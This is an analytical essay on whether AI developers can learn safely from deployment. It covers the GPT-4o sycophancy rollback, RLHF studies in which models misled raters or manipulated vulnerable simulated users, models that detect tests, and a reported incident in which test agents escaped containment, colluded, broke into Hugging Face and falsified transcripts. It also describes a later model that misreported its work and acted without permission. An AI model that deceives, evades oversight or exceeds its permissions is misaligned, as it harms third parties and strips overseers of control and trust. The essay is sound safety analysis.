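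OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company had first given a simpler explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

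The second account, published three days later, shows that OpenAI had some warning. Automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gave it to a small number of them and compared their responses with those of people using the old version. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but no launch test measured it. The company launched the new version on the basis of the test results, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

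The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then watched early usage and user feedback for two days. Meanwhile, users widely reported that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

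Supporters of learning through use can point out that the public exposed in three days a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI drew the same lesson, and drew it again later from its long-running model. The company had also kept a working version to return to, as Gilb recommended for evolutionary projects.

But OpenAI had already written this requirement down. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI did not check the model against it. An engineer who writes the specification first would have turned that line into a test, and OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process.

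The case also fits Wentworth's warning about rewarding people on the same measure that is used to find faults. OpenAI trained the model partly on users' approval, then relied on users' approval to decide whether to release it. The public complaints were a separate source of information, and they came because the flattery was extreme. A slightly less flattering model might have passed the same tests without anyone complaining, and the episode can't show how often that happens.

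### Whether training on approval hides errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could check whether the answers people approved were correct.

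For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For the programming tasks, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups were paid more for correct judgements.

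| Training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task. Wen and colleagues found that the trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that could be wrong yet pass every test the students wrote. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

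Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll tried to build on this work and found faults in the training. They explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model for the questions was never given the passage. The language model was given only the beginning, which in almost nine cases out of ten lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. A model trained this way can learn only to sound correct.

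They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original model's accuracy had stayed at around 50 percent, no better than guessing. They repeated only one of the three setups and did not have people judge the new answers. They would be somewhat surprised if similar faults explained most of the effect on programs, where about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

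In a statement included in another version of the critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to read long documents. That is a fair description of many raters. It doesn't explain why the language model should also lack the passage, though they noted that common training software often cuts long texts short. The size of the effect on questions is therefore doubtful. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither the judge nor the model has enough information to know what is true.

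Carroll accepted that the underlying danger was real, and had helped to demonstrate it in models that learn directly from users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.

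In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement to give in, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving the rest sensible advice. Such models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

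Another language model simulated the users, and the researchers wrote hints of gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable ones, so real vulnerable users might be harder to identify. Even so, the result shows why an average rating is a poor safeguard. A tester who isn't easily led would see only the sensible advice. Yet even 2 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025 would be 10 million people.

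Later work gives some support to the idea that people can approve of incorrect answers, but does not show how often they do. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators had trouble spotting contradictions in fluent answers, often skimmed them, and sometimes filled in the gaps themselves. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a preference for agreement in people's ratings can pass into the reward model and then into a chatbot's behaviour. Developers could therefore check the ratings for this preference before training on them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares its own experiment, on models of 8 to 72 billion parameters, with separate work on a much larger model. In both, standard tests missed the fault they were supposed to catch.

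### When a model recognises a test

Developers can try to find these faults before release with tests they have kept out of training. But a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, in which case a good result may be weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, measured how often this recognition occurs. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classed about 99 to 100 percent of the records from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of the real conversations. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test 27 percent of the time, compared with about 1 in 5,500 conversations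 in real use.

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. But the researchers found that thoughts about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in simulated use. They could count only the thoughts the model wrote down. The finding is a good reason to observe models in real use, as OpenAI recommends. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky, who expected AI systems to look more aligned than they are while people are studying them.

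### Replaying old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a way to get some of the benefits of real use before releasing a model. Researchers take past conversations from users who allow this, remove identifying details, and delete the old model's last reply. A candidate model writes a new reply, and another model checks it for both known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The original users never see the new replies, so bad ones don't harm them.

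Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release. They filed their first forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and filed new ones before looking at the results.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across all the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Simulating deployment predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by at least half, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. The simulation also correctly forecast a large increase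 in GPT-5.4 lying about its use of tools, from 65 to about 200 cases per 100,000 replies.

But over all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, it was no better than assuming that the new model would behave like the old one. Some forecasts were also badly wrong:

| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
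| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The researchers found that the simulation would have uncovered the behaviour before it appeared in GPT-5.1, but the simulation later underestimated its rate in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, and they think they can reduce these differences.

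The emotional reliance forecast is more worrying after the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI expected the problem to become slightly less common, but it became more than twice as common. The method replays only one reply at a time, so it may be poorly suited to a problem that develops as somebody returns to a chatbot day after day, though simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments. Replaying single replies would also be a poor way to find failures like those of OpenAI's long-running model, some of which were visible only in a sequence of steps.

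Rare failures are also a problem. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers examined roughly 700,000 replies after GPT-5.4's release, and for a sample of that size the rule of three gives a similar limit, about 1 in 230,000. For unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour they claimed a much weaker limit of about 1 in 35,000, because they assumed their search would reliably find a new problem only if it occurred at least ten times. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a million simulated conversations.

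More computing power can extend these limits, but the old records won't contain the things people ask for when a new model can do something its predecessors couldn't. OpenAI therefore continues to run adversarial tests and to analyze rare dangers separately, methods that require someone to imagine the failure first.

### Harms that build up slowly

Some common harms are hard to notice because they are small or delayed, or because they fall on people who did not choose the product. Leaded petrol, one of Wentworth's examples, had all these features. Many people who breathed the exhaust did not own a car, and the damage to children's minds accumulated over years.

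People did notice the harm where it was fast and concentrated. Workers who made the lead additive in the 1920s became delirious and died, and newspapers reported it. Children who lived near busy roads had no such obvious symptoms.

If leaded exhaust lowered each child's IQ by three points, no parent or teacher could have seen the loss in a particular child, because scores typically differ from the average by about 15 points. A researcher would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting it by comparing about 400 exposed children with 400 similar unexposed children, a much smaller study than a search for rare failures would need. But she would have had to suspect that lead affected intelligence, test for it, and find enough children who had grown up away from traffic. More cars on the road would not have made the harm easier to see, and would have made unexposed children harder to find.

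After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help it detect advice that people come to regret. Measuring satisfaction would not have revealed the harm from leaded petrol, because drivers were satisfied with it for decades and many of the people it harmed were not customers. OpenAI also noted that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. If such advice gradually made people more isolated or less able to make decisions, they might still rate it highly.

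Developers could look for such effects by releasing a system to some groups later than others and comparing how the groups fare over months or years. They would have to decide beforehand what to measure, such as how often people see their friends, so they would need part of a specification before they could learn from use. They would also have to release slowly enough for the effect to appear, whereas OpenAI finished releasing the April 2025 update on the second day of the rollout.

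## Whether an error can be undone

Releasing a system slowly makes people wait for its benefits. The delay makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible, meaning that nobody could repair the harm or that the mistake would take away the ability to correct later ones. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, at first for projects that would permanently change a natural area.

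### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a piece of land before anyone knows the long-term consequences. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. A planner who expects to learn more has a stronger reason to wait, because he can still develop the land later but can't restore it once it is developed. OECD guidance calls the value of the information gained by waiting "quasi-option value". It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible, and there is something to learn in the meantime.

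Suppose an AI developer has a system that people could use for two periods. There is a 0.1 chance that it is harmful. If it is good, it yields benefits worth 10 in each period. If it is harmful, it does permanent damage of 100. Weighting each outcome by its probability, as in Boehm's risk exposure, makes releasing the system now worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Now suppose that one period of testing would reveal the truth. The developer gives up the first period's benefits but releases only a good system, so waiting is worth

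0.9 × 10 = 9

Waiting wins, but not by much. If the chance of harm were below 1 in 11, releasing at once would be better.

The answer changes if the developer can notice the harm and stop it after a loss of 5. Releasing now is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, almost twice as much as waiting. Waiting would be better only if the loss before stopping exceeded 90.

Waiting is also worth less if the tests are imperfect. If they catch a share q of harmful systems, waiting is worth 9 − 10 × (1 − q), which is more than 8 only when q exceeds 0.9.

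| Situation | Release now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, tests reveal the truth | 8 | 9 |
| Permanent harm, tests catch 90 percent of harmful systems | 8 | 8 |
| Permanent harm, tests catch half of them | 8 | 4 |
| Permanent harm, tests reveal nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Harm stops after a loss of 5, tests reveal the truth | 17.5 | 9 |

In the fourth row, the developer learns nothing by waiting. With only one period of benefits left, a release would be worth 9 − 10 = −1, so the best choice is never to release. Delay therefore helps only if the developer can learn something without exposing anyone. Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days after the company's own tests had missed it, so that company would have trouble showing that it can catch nine harmful systems in ten.

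Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected an economist who had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of waiting. In the example, the chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 0 to 9, so the quasi-option value is 9, but waiting is worth only 1 more than releasing now. If the chance of harm were 0.05, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 5, but releasing now would be worth 14 and waiting only 9.5. As Arrow and Fisher had already pointed out, irreversibility counts against a decision, but the benefits can outweigh it.

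According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the preference for waiting holds more widely in theory than economists had recognised, but it fails when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

### When only use can teach

Fisher and Hanemann distinguished learning that is independent of a project from learning that depends on carrying it out. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, but an oil company usually has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea. If nobody can learn the consequences of a project without starting it, the case for starting it is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was more relevant to most environmental decisions, but called this an empirical question. They also asked how much development is needed to obtain the information.

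Supporters of gradual release can use this argument. Suppose the developer in the example can learn nothing from tests, but releasing the system to 5 percent of users for one period would reveal whether it is harmful. If the harm is also 5 percent as large as in a full release, the developer loses 0.05 on average in the first period. In the second, it releases the system to everyone only if it is good, and gains 9 on average. The total is 8.95, which is better than either releasing to everyone immediately or never releasing.

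But suppose that one user is enough to set off the full damage of 100. The trial then brings in 0.45 on average, risks an average loss of 10, and leads to the same gain of 9, so it is worth −0.55 and the developer would do better to abandon the system. Iterative deployment therefore relies on the assumption that a small release can do only a little harm. This is reasonable for bad advice, which affects the people who receive it, but less so for a system that can copy itself, publish a secret or attack other computers.

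Economists who model AI adoption disagree for much the same reason. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and they find that adoption should usually start slowly and then speed up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. Companies that don't pay for all the damage will adopt it too quickly.

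Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that this conclusion depends on how regulators learn. If harms can be discovered only through real use, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner and gives regulators more time to react. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse it.

Neither model shows which assumption is true of AI, and each is probably true of different faults. OpenAI detected GPT-5.4's lying about tools before release by replaying old conversations, which harmed no one, but it discovered the rise in emotional reliance only after release.

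### Small errors and final ones

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the best-known general defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to the demand that people show something is harmless before they try it, which he called "trial without error". He argued that people can't foresee most dangers and that they discover them by making small mistakes. Forbidding a trial also leaves existing dangers in place. If the system in the example diagnoses disease, the benefit lost by waiting includes the lives of patients it would have saved. Wildavsky thought that when dangers are uncertain, societies should usually invest more in resilience, the ability to recover from whatever goes wrong, than in trying to anticipate everything.

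The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion about one class of dangers in *Existential Risks* (2002). He defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Trial and error can't deal with such risks, he argued, because nobody would be able to learn from the error. He also warned against relying on institutions and attitudes that people developed while managing dangers they could survive. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to AI with his idea of a first critical try.

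Wildavsky's argument holds only if people survive and can recover, and Bostrom did not object to learning from ordinary accidents, so the two positions are compatible until they are applied to a technology whose worst outcome nobody knows. If the permanent damage in the example were 1,000,000 instead of 100, waiting to learn the truth would be better than releasing whenever the chance of harm exceeded about 1 in 100,000. No developer can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely. A follower of Wildavsky could say that such reasoning would rule out almost any new technology, because somebody can always imagine a large enough loss. A follower of Bostrom could answer that being unable to measure the chance is no reason to assume it is small. The dispute then depends on whether there are specific reasons to expect an error that cannot be undone, such as the deception that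 Wentworth and Yudkowsky describe.

### Learning when some mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses the "Heaven or Hell" problem to describe the basic difficulty of learning when some mistakes are permanent. A program chooses between two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Nothing indicates which is which, so no way of learning can guarantee a good result. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the program can make up for any mistake later, or that somebody will return it to the starting point.

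More experimenting can make an irreversible error more likely. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that a program designed to end up acting optimally in any environment will eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, unless the environment offers near-perfect rewards indefinitely. Such a program has to keep trying everything. For most programs, losing the ability to destroy themselves would mean that something had incapacitated them.

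A program can avoid some of these experiments by asking somebody who already knows what is safe. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised program that has a mentor, who may be a person. The program assigns a probability to each of many rival models of how the world works. It selects the most probable models, enough to make up a set share of the total probability, say 95 percent, and chooses the plan whose worst result among them is best. If the mentor might do much better, or if every plan could end in zero reward, the program lets the mentor act.

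Cohen and Hutter prove that the program eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of its asking for help falls to zero. It can also avoid disasters that its designers don't know how to describe, so they don't have to write those requirements down. For any event that has never happened, one of the program's models matches the real world exactly until that event and then predicts zero reward forever. Experience can't count against this model before the event happens. A sufficiently pessimistic program therefore keeps the model on its list, and either avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

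The program has to be extremely pessimistic for this to work. The chance that it will ever be the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

Here β is the share of belief that the program covers, w is the probability it first gave to the true model of the world, and c is the initial probability of the disaster model divided by w. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, β has to be 99.99999 percent to bring the chance down to 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter point out that a long period in which the mentor makes every decision would raise w in practice. They also acknowledge that the full method requires too much computation to run on a powerful program. The guarantee holds only if the program's models include the true one.

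Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for a method that needs less calculation. They score each decision by its chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiply the scores. A program that is 99.9 percent safe on each decision has only a 37 percent chance of making 1,000 decisions without a catastrophe. Ordinary learning theory is less strict and requires only that the average loss per decision shrink. By that standard, a surgical robot that killed 100 patients in its first 10,000 operations and 1,000 in its first million would be learning well. Plaut and colleagues instead wanted the total risk of catastrophe to come as close as possible to the mentor's.

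They assume that whatever the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even then, they prove, a program that asks for help on a shrinking share of its decisions is almost certain in the worst case to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. If the possible situations fall into many small regions, and the right action in one region gives no information about the right action in the next, a program that seldom asks will have had no help in most regions and will have to guess.

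The result is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough for a program to learn when nothing is at stake. The program then mostly follows the rule that best fits the mentor's past answers, but asks the mentor when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. Both its extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks fall towards zero. The 2025 paper extends this to programs that must also earn high rewards, in a world where one action can permanently close off others and nobody ever resets the program.

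These guarantees improve slowly as the program makes more decisions. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the guaranteed limit on the share of decisions on which the program asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Halving that limit takes 64 times as many decisions when n is 1 and about four trillion times as many when n is 10. A real program might do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

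The results also depend on the mentor. A surgeon can advise a surgical robot, but Plaut and colleagues suggest perhaps avoiding applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. Wentworth's medieval lord, for example, could not have mentored anyone about gunpowder. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor who watches a program and steps in when necessary may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions, even one she would never have carried out herself. OpenAI's long-running model got past its controls with sequences like that.

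### An escape during testing

The two-period example treats testing as harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models for hacking ability, partly to decide what safeguards a release would need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents running on these models escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the attack.

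The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

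OpenAI attributes the attack largely to agents trying to cheat by looking up solutions online. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored their answers worked. The agents believed it would reject a right answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version didn't check how answers were obtained, so agents that already had a right answer gained nothing from the break-in.

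In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant. They removed exposed credentials and then rebuilt the damaged service, which also happened to erase the agents' messages. But the cause remained, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

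Nobody outside OpenAI was using the model, but its agents still reached other companies' systems. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. They also took control of part of an application that a customer was running at Modal, another cloud company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but an OpenAI alarm led staff to the agents only on 19 July. By then the agents had returned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a group of research computers. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or products.

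The model also had fewer safeguards inside the company than a public product would have had. When OpenAI later tested the models with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software around them, their tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. How limited a trial is therefore depends less on the number of users than on what the system can reach and how soon somebody would notice if it reached further.

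Some agents hesitated, as the programs in the theory are supposed to. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it thought it should not harm real systems. Another agent taking part in the attack then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation, although it had not come from a person. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

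Much of the damage could be repaired. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI isolated the internal model and delayed its most advanced training runs. But the agents had obtained some private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. Deleting the dataset would not delete any copies other people had made.

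A company can repair only the damage it knows about, and the records of this incident are imperfect. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July. They had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, though METR says the report notes any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

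The damage also stayed modest because of what the agents were trying to do. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). It was exploring what it could do, somewhat cautiously. An agent with the same access that was trying to destroy data could probably have done far more harm, and OpenAI's containment would not have stopped it.

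OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Wildavsky's followers could count it as trial and error working, since people found a serious fault while the harm was small enough for society to absorb. But *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the METR investigators, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". This incident doesn't guarantee that the next failure will also be small enough to learn from.

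### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could isolate its model because nobody else had a copy. It could restore an older GPT-4o for the same reason, but doing so did not undo decisions users had already made based on the newer version's advice.

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, gives up this control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. If the developer later finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them.

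In the two-period example, a developer who can withdraw the system after a loss of 5 expects 17.5 from releasing it now. A developer who publishes the weights immediately expects 8, because the harm can't be stopped. The developer could also run the system on its own computers for the first period and publish the weights in the second if the system proves to be good. This is also worth 17.5, so in the example the developer loses nothing by waiting one period to decide whether to publish.

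The example leaves out the benefits of open weights. Outside researchers can study the model and find faults that its developer missed, and users don't have to worry that the company will change or withdraw a model they depend on. Publishing a model may also add little danger if equally capable ones are already available. But the argument for holding the weights back at first gets stronger as models become more capable, because the possible harm grows and the developer still can't undo the release.

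OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as the models that broke into Hugging Face. If one of the open models behaves the same way, its developer will not be able to isolate it, and the companies it might attack will have to rely on their own security.

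## Whether lessons carry over to the next system in time

The third version of the warehouse screen still subtracted promised stock, as the second had, because the programmer was editing the same program. AI developers can't count on a correction lasting, because they produce the next model by further training or by starting afresh, and the fault may return. Lessons from a release help with the next system only if the two systems are similar enough and there is time to apply them.

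### OpenAI's claim and the history of GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 argument for iterative deployment depends on successive systems being similar. If progress is continuous, the company wrote, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It said it had been cautious with GPT-2 in 2019 because it expected progress to come in a sudden leap.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, was closely involved in the GPT-2 release and disputed this account. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, let a few news outlets try a demonstration, and withheld the full model for fear of misuse. Many academics thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI later released part of the model and, months afterwards, all of it. Brundage said that the company had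 shared lessons at each step, which made GPT-2 an early example of iterative deployment. He also said that none of the caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

He was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the new account made concerns look alarmist, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without it, the rule would be to "just keep shipping". OpenAI's post doesn't go that far, and says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But a company that sees its most cautious release as a mistake will probably find the next delay harder to justify.

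GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but thezvi points out in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that nobody knew this in 2019, when critics wanted OpenAI to release the whole model immediately, which would have been irreversible. He supports iterative deployment only if developers also use it to work out when to stop.

### What "continuous" means

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as the author's own view, notes that progress can be continuous, and therefore predictable, and still be extremely fast. Forecasters call progress continuous when each new result falls on the line they would have drawn through the earlier ones. OpenAI itself expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s.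 Being able to predict such a change would not make it manageable.

The author also objects to OpenAI's claim that it has to learn from deployment because theory is uncertain, arguing that scientists are not obliged to settle a question by running an experiment that might kill everyone. In 2023 OpenAI had written that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because people can't reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. In the 2025 post, OpenAI leaves this out and relies on more capable AI to help align superintelligence, an approach it admits is "not yet proven". The author concludes that a company that thinks its product could cause human extinction has to show that it won't.

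*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump suddenly as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. The assumption relates capabilities to inputs, not to time, so progress could still be very fast if AI systems started doing much of the research. A developer who accepts it can test after each modest increase in inputs, but may have only days between tests.

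### Smooth measures and new behaviour

Even modest increases in computing can bring new abilities. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its instructions, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing. The post infers that a model's risks could change over a threefold increase or less, and that a company that waits for a larger increase before testing again might miss the change.

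Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what people measure. OpenAI has proposed perplexity as the basis of a shared measure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity doesn't capture gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model far better at long tasks by training it to reason, yet see little change in its perplexity. OpenAI called reasoning models a "new paradigm" in the same 2025 post that described progress as continuous.

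Behaviour can change even between closely related models. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the new model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's tests caught both faults before release, which counts in favour of its process, but the company's progress on GPT-6 Astra's honesty had not fully carried over to the next model.

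There is also evidence that models resemble one another. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes two cheaper models trained "with similar methods" to Astra's, so lessons from Astra should apply best to them. When OpenAI forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, assuming it would behave like the previous model worked about as well as simulating its release. Some faults recur across companies. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in July, another of its models reached the internet in September, and Anthropic has disclosed that its Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) in 1.5 percent of test runs. A lesson about containment from any of these models would have been useful for the others.

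So the record supports a weaker claim than OpenAI's. Developers usually learn something about the next system from the current one, but they can't tell beforehand which of its good qualities will remain after the next round of training.

### Safeguards that fail together

Developers who expect surprises use several safeguards at once, so one can catch what another misses. As with Bowman's tests for misalignment, this works well only if the safeguards fail for different reasons.

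A change in the system can make safeguards that normally fail independently fail together. Suppose there are three safeguards, and on an ordinary new model each misses 5 percent of dangerous actions, independently. All three then miss about 1 in 8,000. Now suppose that one new model in ten is so different that each safeguard misses 80 percent. Averaged over all new models, the share that gets past all three is

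0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.051

or about 1 in 20. Tests on ordinary models would give no hint of this.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) assessed seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, early deception, or tasks that are as hard to check as to do. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was vulnerable to five of the seven. Two other techniques were vulnerable to the same five and one more. One replaces the human raters with an AI system. The other uses a weaker system to supervise the training of a stronger one, so a large jump between generations may leave the supervisor unable to give useful feedback. All three techniques add little to the cost of current training methods.

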